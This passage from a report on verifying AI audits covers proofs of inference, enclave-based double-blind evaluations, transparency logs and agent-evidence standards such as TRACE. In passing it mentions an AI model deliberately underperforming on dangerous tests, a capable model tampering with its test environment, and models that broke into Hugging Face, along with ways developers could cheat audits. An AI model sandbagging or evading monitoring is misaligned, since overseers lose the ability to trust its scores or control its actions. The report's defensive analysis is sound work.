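Proofs of training are much further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it adds up separate measurements of each type of operation on artificial data. At FlashProve's speed, even proving a single pass over 10 trillion tokens of training text would take one H100 chip about 2,900 years, and training requires more work per token than answering questions does. So for frontier models, ZkAudit's audit proofs look increasingly practical, but its training proofs do not.

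### Checking the proof on a blockchain

A developer could record the hash of its weights on a blockchain and let a smart contract check the proofs. *Toward Web 4.0* describes ERC-7992, an Ethereum standard for registering models and verifying proofs about them. If the developer had put down a deposit and pledged that its model would answer at most 20 of 100 hacking questions correctly, the contract could return the deposit as soon as it received a valid proof that the score was within that limit. The contract would not need an oracle, because it can check the calculation itself.

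The fee for verifying a compact proof should be small. Verification usually takes 200,000 to 500,000 units of gas. An ERC-8004 rating takes at least 41,000 units, and the typical rating on Ethereum cost 5.5 cents in early 2026. At the same price per unit of gas, one verification would have cost at most 27 to 67 cents.

The latest proofs for language models are far too large to send to an Ethereum contract. Sending this much data uses at least 40 gas for almost every byte, so FlashProve's 18.8 MB proof would need about 750 million gas. Since December 2025, Ethereum has limited each transaction to about 16.8 million gas. One solution is *recursion*, in which the developer makes a second, much smaller proof that the verifier's software accepted the first. Solberg has built some of the components but not yet a complete system.

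A website would often work as well as a blockchain, because a false proof fails the check wherever it is stored. Readers could download the proof from the developer's website and check it with free software. They would have to trust that software, just as they would have to trust the code in a smart contract. Mathematicians' proof-checking software has confirmed that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but the programs that implement it have only been tested.

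The hash of the weights needs more protection than the proof, since the developer could replace the hash or show auditors and customers different hashes. A blockchain would prevent both, but so could a transparency log with a reliable timestamp. South and colleagues suggest that smart contracts could pay rewards to customers who catch a developer cheating, but note that ordinary terms of service could do the same. A smart contract is therefore most useful if people don't trust the developer to pay.

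A blockchain can also help when developers prove only a random sample of the calculation. In Lim and Yong's method, the developer first commits to the intermediate results and then learns which parts it must prove. If the choice of parts depends only on that commitment, the developer can keep changing a false result until the sample misses it. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. Recording one commitment on a blockchain and then using a later public random number to pick the sample would prevent this. An independent service that recorded commitments in order could replace the blockchain.

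### Faithful proofs of weak tests

A proof doesn't show whether a test is any good. South and colleagues point out that a developer could train a model to do well on a particular benchmark and then honestly serve that model. The proofs would all be valid, but the model could still be bad. Similarly, if a model deliberately underperformed on dangerous tasks, the proof of its misleadingly low score would be valid.

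Zero-knowledge proofs protect the developer's secrets much better than the auditor's, because the developer has to run the model on the auditor's questions and therefore sees them. The auditor can choose the questions after the developer has committed to the weights, so that the developer can't train that model on them, although it can still train the next one. South and colleagues suggest keeping a benchmark private and publishing only its hash, but this would hide the questions only from the public.

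A more persuasive reply is that the commitment allows better tests later. If researchers discover a new weakness next year, they can ask for a proof of how the committed model handles it, and the developer can't quietly substitute a repaired version. The developer must still have the old weights and agree to the test. Such a test would be useful after an accident, to find out whether an earlier model had the same flaw.

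### Which model answered the customer

A valid test score also doesn't show that customers get the tested model. South and colleagues describe a developer that makes a safe but less capable version of its model, publishes that version's safety results and then serves the original. To rule this out, the developer would also have to prove that its answers to customers come from the tested model.

The developer can send the answer at once and the proof later, so customers don't have to wait. South and colleagues call this "predict, then prove". Proving everything would still take a lot of computing time. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) puts FlashProve's proving time per chip at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the same text.

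Random checks would take far less computing. If the developer had to prove one answer in 1,000, the extra computing would probably be below 10%. If it secretly used a cheaper model for a tenth of its answers, each answer would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it, and the chance of detection would reach 95% after about 30,000 answers. Large services would pass that number quickly. The developer must not know in advance which answers it will have to prove, and refusing to prove one must count against it.

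Customers could choose which answers to check, but few would have a financial reason to pay for a check. If a check costs *c* and exposes a false answer with probability *p*, a customer needs a reward of *c*/*p* for each false answer exposed to break even on average. At 6.4 cents per check and one false answer in 100, that reward is $6.40. If the developer is honest, *p* is zero and every customer who pays for a check loses money. A regulator or the developer would probably have to fund the checks.

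Because models' answers are partly random, a dishonest developer could also claim that its real model happened to produce the cheaper model's answer. Sable prevents this by deriving the random choices from a number that the customer supplies. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check the random choices.

Song's own system works with the model that companies actually serve, including its fractional values, and proves random parts of the calculation behind an answer. But at the default setting, a developer could skip just under half of the computation behind every answer and never fail a check. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would require 6.6 times as many samples.

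Auditors who can see the weights can use methods that need less computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes compact fingerprints of a model's intermediate results, which an auditor can check against results from its own copy of the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes spot checks on Llama-2-7B that a customer can verify in about 12 milliseconds, but each check reveals some of the weights. Neither method would let the general public check a closed model.

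Developers may themselves want proof of which model is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, notes that such proof could reveal tampering by insiders. The best method depends on how many answers need checking and whom people are willing to trust. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits, sampling for busy services, and secure enclaves where users accept having to trust the hardware. Enclaves are much cheaper to run than zero-knowledge proofs.

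## Testing a Gemini model in a secure enclave without a blockchain

A developer that uses zero-knowledge proofs to prove a test score has to run the test itself, so it sees the evaluator's questions. A secure enclave can hide both the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator. Google DeepMind announced two tests of this kind on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes them as the first for a proprietary, frontier-class model.

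Both tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap member of Google's Gemini family. AVERI ran the first test with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second with its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. OpenMined's PySyft software coordinated the tests, which did not use a blockchain.

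"Frontier-class" is a generous description of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* dates from July 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* describes a newer model in the same line. In January, Brundage, a co-author of the pilot's technical report, defined the frontier as AI no more than a year behind the state of the art, and the model no longer met that definition. The pilot is therefore better evidence that organisations will trust enclaves with real secrets than that enclaves can handle the largest models.

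### Why both sides wanted secrecy

A contract can forbid a developer from keeping the prompts that reach its servers during an ordinary test, but it can't rule out accidents. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the pilot's technical report, cites research that found strong signs of leaked test data in about half of 31 models.

Developers could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, but most consider them too valuable to share. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing methods were especially poor at protecting the evaluator's privacy.

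OpenMined had tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, using public files instead of secret ones. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe running GPT-2, an old open model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the rest was spent writing, reviewing and approving the code. In 2026, people's work on legal agreements and code review again took more effort than the computing.

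The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed in March to work with OpenMined on confidential evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

### From a secret in the chip to a signed statement

Chip makers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a company they don't fully trust. With Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the enclave is a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that can share a physical machine with others. At startup, the chip creates a key that the physical machine's owner can't read, and uses it to encrypt the virtual machine's memory.

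Encryption isn't enough by itself, because the software inside the enclave could simply send the data to someone. Hardware attestation lets a customer check that software before handing anything over:

1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before giving it control, from the firmware up to the application. Engineers call these hashes *measurements*.
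3. The enclave creates a new pair of keys for receiving data.
4. The customer sends a random number. The chip signs a statement that contains this number, the measurements and the enclave's new public key.
5. The customer checks the signature, the certificate and the random number, and compares the measurements with those of the software they have approved.
6. If everything matches, the customer encrypts their data and sends the enclave the key to open it, locked with the enclave's public key. No other machine can unlock it.

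The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old statement. Putting the public key in the statement stops an attacker from showing the customer a genuine enclave while collecting the data on another machine.

Chips commonly combine the measurements into one running value, with the rule

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next layer).

With a starting value of 0 and three layers whose hashes are *a*, *b* and *c*, the final value is H(H(H(0 ‖ *a*) ‖ *b*) ‖ *c*). If someone alters the first layer, the final value changes, and they can't restore the original value by changing later layers unless they break the hash function.

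A measurement is useful only if the customer knows which software it belongs to. Ideally the source code is public and the build is *reproducible*, meaning anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file. Then one honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and getting a different hash.

Large AI models run on GPUs, which need the same protection. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that Nvidia's GPUs produce their own attestation and encrypt the connection to the main processor. The GPU releases the keys for this connection only after the attestation checks succeed.

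### Approving code that nobody may fully read

In a double-blind test, both sides bring secret data and may also bring secret code. Trask and colleagues set out this procedure:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the prompts and the test code.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. That party can turn the enclave off but has no other special powers.
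3. Each side obtains the enclave's attestation.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a fake model or fake prompts for the other to practise with.
5. Each side uploads its real code and data, and may black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they agreed on.

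Blacked-out code could copy the evaluator's prompts and send them to the developer. To prevent this, the procedure uses an *allowlist*, a list of permitted operations. Code that runs an AI model mostly performs routine steps, such as adding and multiplying arrays of numbers, and open-source libraries provide operations for these that can't access the network. A program checks that the blacked-out code uses only operations on the list, so the evaluator knows that the code can't send the prompts anywhere.

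The allowlist doesn't show that the hidden code runs the model honestly. A developer could use only permitted arithmetic and still make the model more cautious during a test.

### What the pilot ran, and where it fell short

The pilot used one Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 GPU. AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts. Its staff later decrypted and graded the responses, so the attestation covers the software that produced the responses but not the grading.

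Trask and colleagues don't report any scores or the number of prompts they used. The pilot shows that the procedure can work, but the public learned nothing about how safe the model is. Even a good score would have had limited meaning, since MLCommons warns that doing well on its benchmark does not mean that a model is safe.

Hiding the responses also makes failures harder to fix, because Google can't see them. The evaluator could share some examples, but it would then have to retire those prompts.

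The pilot fell short of its own design in three respects, all of which Trask and colleagues acknowledge:

- Rewriting Google's code to use only open-source operations would have taken too much work. AVERI could therefore not inspect all of it, and the allowlist did not cover all of it either. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system but can't reproduce the builds exactly, because the build process uses private signing keys.
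- Google's own services sign and verify the attestation.

These gaps matter more than usual because Google owned both the machine and the model, and was the party from which the evaluators most wanted to hide their prompts. The normal argument for enclaves is that a cloud company would have to collude with a chip maker to read a customer's data, and has little reason to. That argument is weaker when the cloud company's own model is being tested. There is no sign that Google looked at the prompts, and it would have risked a scandal for very little. But the evaluators still relied on Google's good behaviour more than the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" implies. Using another company's cloud, as the 2024 trial did with Microsoft's, would reduce this problem, but Google would then have to put its encrypted weights on a competitor's machines.

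### Letting customers check the model

The Gemini pilot ended with the test, so customers can't tell whether the model that answers them is the one AVERI examined. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-stage design that adds this check.

In the optional preparation stage, an enclave compresses the model and signs the hashes of the original and compressed versions. In the audit stage, an enclave runs the auditor's code and questions on the model. It then signs a statement linking the model's hash, the test's hash and the result, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.

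In the *use* stage, an enclave loads the model for customers, hashes it and shuts down if the hash differs from the audited one. A customer checks the enclave's attestation and sends an encrypted question. The enclave returns the answer with a signed statement covering the model's hash, the question, the answer and the audit result. If the answer is dangerous, the customer can give the statement to a regulator as evidence that an audited model produced the answer.

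This links the audit to the product much more strongly than a matching name on a website does, but it only works if the developer serves customers from enclaves and the measurements include any filters and standing instructions. Compression is another weak point, because the signed hashes show that the compressed model came from the original but not that the two behave alike. In Schnabl and colleagues' tests, a compressed model in an enclave scored 51.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while an uncompressed copy on a GPU scored 58.9%. The two set-ups also allowed different lengths of text, which may explain part of the gap.

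### What enclaves cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| Set-up | Rent per hour | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 |
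| GPU, no enclave | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 |

According to the paper's introduction, the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as a GPU. The first figure is right, but the second is the ordinary processor's cost divided by the GPU's ($2.61/$0.12). By the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU ($5.80/$0.12).

The prototype enclave couldn't use a GPU, which explains most of the gap between it and the GPU. It was only about 10% slower than the ordinary processor, and it cost twice as much mainly because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with GPUs to have an overhead of around five times.

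Newer measurements of the slowdown are far lower. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested the type of machine that the Gemini pilot used. At a steady rate of requests, turning on the enclave reduced tokens per second by 15% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 30-billion-parameter one, and responses took 21% and 27% longer, respectively. Asad and Grunseid, whose company sells confidential computing, measured a loss of 1–3% on Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard software.

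Trask and colleagues put the overhead at under 5%, but they took this figure from a 2023 Nvidia blog post rather than measuring it in the pilot. For the pilot's hardware, 15–20% seems a safer assumption. The added cost is trivial for an audit. If a test used 10 million tokens at the GPU price in the table, a 17% loss of speed would raise the bill from $12 to about $14.50. Zero-knowledge proofs, by comparison, can take dozens of times as much computing as generating the answers.

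Size is a bigger obstacle than speed. The pilot's GPU has 80 GB of memory, and participants at *AViD Workshop 2026* in May considered current enclaves generally unsuitable for frontier models that need several terabytes. But the limit is rising. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 397 billion parameters across eight B200s, with nearly 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total. A trillion-parameter model would fit in that memory at one byte per parameter. Their tests did not cover enclaves that span several machines, which the largest models would need.

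### Valid attestations that cover too little

An attestation covers only what the enclave measured, and designers can easily leave something out. Meta built a service that uses AI to summarise WhatsApp messages inside enclaves, so that Meta can't read them. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports that the security company Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them severe, when it reviewed the service before launch.

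In one case, the enclave loaded some settings after measuring its software. A malicious insider could have used those settings to run other code, and the attestation would still have passed every check. The enclave also failed to measure some information about its hardware, which could have given an attacker access to protected memory. Because attestations had no random number from the user, someone who broke into an enclave once could have impersonated it indefinitely. Meta fixed 16 of the problems fully and four partly before launch, and gave reasons for leaving eight minor ones.

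A safety test could go wrong in the same way without hacking. Suppose an enclave reads the model's standing instructions from an unmeasured file. The developer could add "refuse anything doubtful" before the audit and delete it afterwards, and the hashes would still match. Evaluators therefore need a list of everything that can affect the model's answers, and should check that the measurements include all of it.

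Software can also change after the enclave measures it. Trask and colleagues warn that an administrator who can log in to a badly configured enclave could change the code after the enclave has signed the hashes. A capable model that found a similar opening might do the same, so Trask and colleagues seem too optimistic when they speculate that if a model tampered with its test environment, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt at once. Catching such a model would require continuous monitoring as well as attestation.

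The hardware also has weaknesses. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 in which someone with access to the machine places a device between the memory and its slot to extract secrets. Both work because the chip encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way each time, and only a hardware change can fix this. Guards at a data centre make such attacks harder for outsiders, but not for the company that employs the guards. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the secret behind attestations on first-generation AMD SEV-SNP processors using software alone, without physical access.

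Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. This makes results harder to fake, because an attacker would have to break every enclave, but it makes secrets easier to steal, because breaking one is enough. If two designs each have an independent 5% chance of being broken, an attacker has a 0.25% chance of faking a result and a 9.75% chance of stealing the weights.

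### Whom the evaluators and Google had to trust

Enclaves replaced some of the trust that an ordinary test requires, but the pilot still depended on several organisations.

| Organisation | What others had to trust it to do |
|---|---|
| Intel and Nvidia | Keep their signing keys secret and make chips that resist attack |
| Google, as cloud operator | Not exploit its physical access, and verify attestations honestly |
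| Google, as developer | Supply the same model that customers use, and hide nothing harmful in the code that AVERI couldn't inspect |
| OpenMined | Write approval software without serious flaws |
| The evaluators | Understand the code they approved, choose good prompts and grade the responses fairly |

Evaluators could check for a crude model substitution with little effort by sending the same non-secret prompts to the enclave and the public service, much as level 2 auditors would compare the audited and deployed models.

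### What a public ledger would add

The organisations in the pilot knew each other and had signed agreements, so they had little need for a smart contract to enforce the terms. A public ledger could still have helped outsiders by exposing hidden test runs and preserving the attestation.

Trask and colleagues cite research on an AI lab that tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and then published only the best score. Double-blind tests make this kind of selective reporting harder, because the developer can't repeat the test without the evaluator's prompts. But the developer and the evaluator could still agree to run several tests and announce only one. Whichever side rented the enclave could also turn it off before an unwelcome result came out.

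To discourage this, the approved software could run a test only after recording the hashes of the model and the prompts on a public ledger, then add the hash of the results at the end. Anyone could then see if a test had started but never finished. This wouldn't rule out other tests, because the two sides could rehearse with a copy of the software changed to record nothing. Readers would reject a result from that copy because its measurements would differ from those of the approved software, but they wouldn't know about the rehearsal.

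The case for a lasting record is stronger. A thief who extracted a chip's signing key in 2029 could sign a false statement about a test from August 2026, and the signature would look genuine. But the thief couldn't insert the statement into a block from 2026. Readers could therefore still trust attestations recorded on the ledger before the theft, provided nobody had secretly broken the chip earlier. A transparency log with reliable dates would offer much the same protection.

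The technical report doesn't include the hashes of the weights, the prompts or the results, so for now outsiders have very little from the pilot to put on a ledger. Publishing those would matter more than where they are stored. A ledger would not have let AVERI inspect Google's hidden code, removed Google's role in verifying the attestation, or shown that AVERI graded the responses correctly.

A smart contract could also use the enclave as an oracle, for example by returning a developer's bond when the enclave signs a passing score. That would avoid a token vote, but the bond would depend on the chip's security and on every line of the approved code. A $100 million bond would also give people a much stronger reason to attack the enclave than a benchmark score does.

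## Transparency logs: tamper-evident records without a blockchain

A transparency log is an append-only public record that one or a few operators keep and that outsiders can check for rewritten entries. Such a log could hold the attestations from the Gemini pilot, SIGIL's list of approved skills and Tang's hashes of deployed models. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, has been running since 2013.

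### How browsers made public logs compulsory

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser checks a *certificate*, a signed file that links the site's name to its public key. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files, and any authority that browsers accept can issue one for almost any site. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and created more than 500 false certificates. One was for Google's sites, and somebody used it to spy on roughly 300,000 people, most of them in Iran. Google had not requested that certificate and had no list of issued certificates to check.

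Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency in response. It works like this:

1. The authority sends a near-final copy of each new certificate to several public logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed promise to add it, usually within 24 hours.
3. The authority puts these promises into the certificate.
4. The browser rejects a certificate that has too few of them. Chrome requires promises from at least two different operators.
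5. Site owners, or monitoring services that work for them, search the logs for certificates they never requested.

This doesn't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but the site's owner can find out. In 2015 Google discovered from the logs that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for google.com without permission. After further problems, Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's certificates in 2018.

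Google runs some of the logs, and certificate authorities such as Let's Encrypt, DigiCert and Sectigo run others. Chrome has required logging for all new certificates since April 2018. Apple followed that year and Firefox in 2025. The certificate authorities had to comply, because customers would not buy certificates that browsers reject.

Setting up a log for AI audits would be fairly easy, but nothing like the browser exists to make developers use it. Insurers, cloud platforms or government buyers could refuse models whose audits are not logged, though none of them has anything like Chrome's reach. Abuses would also be harder to detect than with certificates. Google can recognise a false certificate because it knows which ones it requested, and an auditor could likewise spot a forged report in its own name. But nobody else would notice that an audit was missing from the log unless the auditor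 had logged its plan beforehand.

### Ten hashes for 1,024 reports

An operator could publish a single hash of its whole list, but a reader would then need every entry to check it. A *Merkle tree*, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle invented, avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs. With four audit reports, A, B, C and D, the operator does the following:

1. It hashes each report, which gives *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.
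2. It hashes these in pairs: *p* = H(*a* ‖ *b*) and *q* = H(*c* ‖ *d*).
3. It hashes the two results together: root = H(*p* ‖ *q*).

The operator then signs the root and the number of reports, producing a signed summary called a *checkpoint*. Real logs also add one marker to a report before hashing it and a different marker to a pair of hashes before hashing them together, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a report.

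An *inclusion proof* shows that a report is in the tree. For report C, the operator supplies *d* and *p*. The reader hashes her copy of C to get *c*, computes *q* = H(*c* ‖ *d*) and then H(*p* ‖ *q*), and compares the result with the signed root. If anyone has changed C, the two will differ. The operator would have to break the hash function to forge a proof.

Proving that a report is in the log takes one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of reports adds only one level. With 1,024 (2^10) reports, the proof needs ten hashes. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 320 bytes long. For a million reports it would be 640 bytes.

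A *consistency proof* shows that the operator has only added to the log. If four more reports arrive and their combined hash is *s*, the new root is H(old root ‖ *s*). A reader who saved the old root needs only *s* to confirm that the first four reports are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Other sizes need a few more hashes, but a proof that ends at 1,024 reports needs at most 11.

Even a tiny error can make these checks fail. In 2021, one wrong bit in a DigiCert log left its entries permanently inconsistent with a root that DigiCert had already signed. DigiCert could not quietly correct the mistake and had to stop using the log for new certificates.

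Neither proof shows what is missing from a log. To find out whether a model had a second, less favourable audit, someone has to read every entry. That is a big job for certificates but an easy one for audits, since the hashes of 1,024 reports take up 32 kilobytes. Anybody could keep a full copy, even with the model's name and a date beside each hash.

### One log, two versions

A dishonest operator can still keep two trees and show them to different people, which is called a *split view*. Suppose a developer persuades the operator to hide a harsh report. The operator shows the auditor a tree that contains the report and everyone else a tree that doesn't. Both trees have valid signatures, inclusion proofs and consistency proofs, so nobody notices anything wrong with their own version.

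An operator that shows an auditor and a customer different trees has to keep doing so indefinitely, because it can't produce a consistency proof from one tree to the other. If the two ever compare checkpoints, different signed roots for the same number of reports prove that the operator cheated. But ordinary readers rarely compare checkpoints. Certificate Transparency reduces the risk mainly by requiring several logs, so that two or more operators would have to collude.

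A more direct defence is to appoint *witnesses*, independent organisations that each store the last checkpoint they saw. When the operator produces a new one, a witness asks for a consistency proof and adds its signature only if the proof is valid. Readers' software rejects any checkpoint with too few witness signatures. Witnessing takes little work, since a witness checks only a few hashes and doesn't read the reports.

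If there are *n* witnesses and readers require *k* signatures, an operator needs at least 2*k* − *n* dishonest witnesses to get two conflicting checkpoints accepted. With five witnesses and three required signatures, one dishonest witness is enough, because the operator can show one tree to two honest witnesses and the other tree to the remaining two, and the dishonest witness can sign both. If readers require four signatures, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses, but the log stalls whenever two witnesses are offline.

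The software company Digital Bazaar uses the same idea in a specification for logs that track changes to a single object. Readers rely on whoever controls the object and on outside witnesses they trust. The company rejects blockchains partly because some use a lot of energy and others concentrate power among those with the most capital. It also says that cryptocurrencies make some governments nervous, which slows adoption.

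### Logs and public blockchains compared

| Question | Transparency log | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Who can keep an entry out? | The operator | Nobody for long, unless almost all block producers refuse it |
| Who pays? | Usually the operator | Whoever makes the entry |
| How long does the record last? | As long as someone keeps a copy with its signed checkpoints | As long as the network stays secure and someone keeps the old blocks |
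| What if the operator quits? | Copies can still be checked, but new entries need a new log | Other computers carry on |

The blockchain's clearest advantage over a transparency log is its resistance to censorship. After the United States sanctioned the Ethereum service Tornado Cash in 2022, more than 70% of Ethereum blocks at one point came through services that left out its transactions. Those transactions still got through, but they took longer. If three-quarters of blocks exclude an entry, it waits four blocks on average, or about 48 seconds. If a log operator refuses an auditor's report, however, the auditor has to find another log.

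The same openness can be a problem. In *Entries Tagged "blockchain"*, a page of his posts, the security expert Bruce Schneier warns that open blockchains are heading for conflict with laws that control information. If someone posted a stolen audit report in full on a blockchain, no operator could take it down.

In choosing between a transparency log and a blockchain, who pays matters more than the total cost. A log for AI audits would be tiny, but if the leading developers paid for it, they might gain influence over its admission rules. With a blockchain, each auditor pays its own small fee. Speed shouldn't decide the choice, since in SIGIL's tests, skills loaded in a fraction of a second from both kinds of storage.

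Neither a transparency log nor a blockchain is automatically permanent. Operators of certificate logs generally close a log after its certificates have expired, so an audit log would need a much longer commitment, perhaps from a national archive. Since July 2025, Ethereum's standard software has let computers delete blocks from before September 2022. Archives still hold these blocks, and anyone can check an archive's copy against the hashes. But a registry that stores its entries in a contract's logs, as Lüthi and colleagues' did, depends on such archives more than one that stores them in the contract's state.

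When a log's operator quits, a successor can copy the old entries into a new log and make the old log's last checkpoint the new log's first entry. Readers then have to accept the successor's key. A blockchain has no single operator who could quit. However, a registry on it may have an owner who can change its rules, and most people read it through a website that somebody has to maintain.

An operator could also combine a transparency log with a blockchain by writing one checkpoint a day to Ethereum from a known account. This would cost about $20 a year at the typical fee for an ERC-8004 rating, however many reports the log held. Everyone would see the same daily checkpoint, so a split view could last only until the next one if readers checked it, though the operator could still refuse entries.

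### SCITT: receipts for signed statements

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has a general design for such logs called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). An issuer signs a statement about a product, for example "We examined this version and found no known security flaws." A log operator checks that the statement meets its published admission rules, adds it to the log and returns a *receipt*, which is a signed inclusion proof. Anyone with the public keys can check the statement and receipt without contacting the issuer or the operator.

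SCITT lets operators choose which kind of log to use. They could use a blockchain, but an ordinary Merkle tree is enough. A receipt shows that the issuer made the statement publicly and can't later deny it, but not that the statement is true.

AI auditors could use SCITT with little change. The statement would contain hashes of the report and of the model's weights and settings, and the admission rules could limit entries to accredited auditors. *Verifiable ACRs*, a February 2026 proposal to the IETF, applies the design to records of AI agents' conversations, with the aim of making them auditable afterwards and stopping participants from denying what they sent.

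### TRACE: receipts for what an agent ran

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) combines SCITT with hardware attestation. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, contributed the specification to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced the contribution on 25 August and named AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute as the specification's other developers. However, the Technology Innovation Institute (2026) lists Microsoft as a supporter rather than a founder.

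A TRACE record is one signed file about an agent's work. PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the page from which programmers download the software, gives an invented example for an agent that processes payments. It contains:

- the agent's identity, and the model's maker, version and weights hash;
- the type of enclave and the measurement of the software inside it;
- the hash of the policy that applied, and whether the software was set to enforce it;
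- the sensitivity of the data;
- the hash of a transcript of the agent's calls to outside tools, and their number (three);
- a verification service's verdict on the attestation, and a link to the record's log entry.

TRACE's registry is a public, append-only Merkle log, and it does not require a distributed ledger. The project already relies on another log for its own software. PyPI lists each release file's entry in Sigstore, a public log of software signatures, and one of these entries is number 1,803,839,626. Even if a single tree held that many entries, proving that it included a given one would take only 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

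TRACE could help show that a deployed model is the one an auditor tested. The auditor would log the hash of the tested weights, and customers would look for the same hash in the agent's records. This would be difficult in the payment example because the agent uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights the company operating the agent would not normally have. An enclave on that company's machine can't measure a model running on someone else's servers, so readers would have to trust the hash without being able to verify it unless the model's provider also supplied an attestation.

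The example also has inconsistent dates. The record's timestamp is 23 June 2025, but the link to its log entry contains a time on 23 June 2026. This is presumably a slip, but software should check for such gaps because in a real record they could mean that somebody had backdated it.

OPAQUE promoted TRACE by pointing to the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), the company argued that written policies and test settings don't prove which controls stayed in force. That is true, and a TRACE record could have shown which policy the software had loaded. But if a model escapes through a flaw that the enclave's software doesn't detect, its later actions may be missing from the transcript.

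TRACE has attracted interest, but there is little public evidence of its use. The Linux Foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads in the ten weeks after its introduction in June. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the count is weak evidence of how many organisations have adopted it. The announcement named no organisation that runs TRACE in its business, and PyPI's page for version 0.1 labelled it a developer preview that might still change incompatibly.

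TRACE's governance is also unsettled. The announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the coalition. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says that under the Linux Foundation "no single company gets to define what counts as proof". That may be true of the file format, but a reader still has to trust the chip maker whose key backs the attestation. Two of TRACE's developers, AMD and Intel, are such chip makers.

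### Proof-of-Control: a standard for evidence about agents

The Advanced AI Society, an industry group led by Tricia Wang, introduced Proof-of-Control v0.1 on 23 September 2026. According to LF Decentralized Trust's *Who's Watching the Machines?* (2026), the standard covers tamper-evident evidence, tied to a known operator, that an agent stayed within the controls it was given. Its six domains are provenance, privacy, portability, authorisation, identity and security. Outsiders should be able to check the evidence without needing special access or relying on the operator's account.

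The launch announcement is much less specific than TRACE's about what a record contains. *How Do You Prove an AI Agent Was Authorized to Act?*, by the vendor insumermodel, described an earlier version with three grades of evidence: self-verifiable, independently verifiable and cryptographically verifiable. If the grades are still in use, buyers will need to ask which one a product meets, because self-verifiable evidence may be little better than the operator's word.

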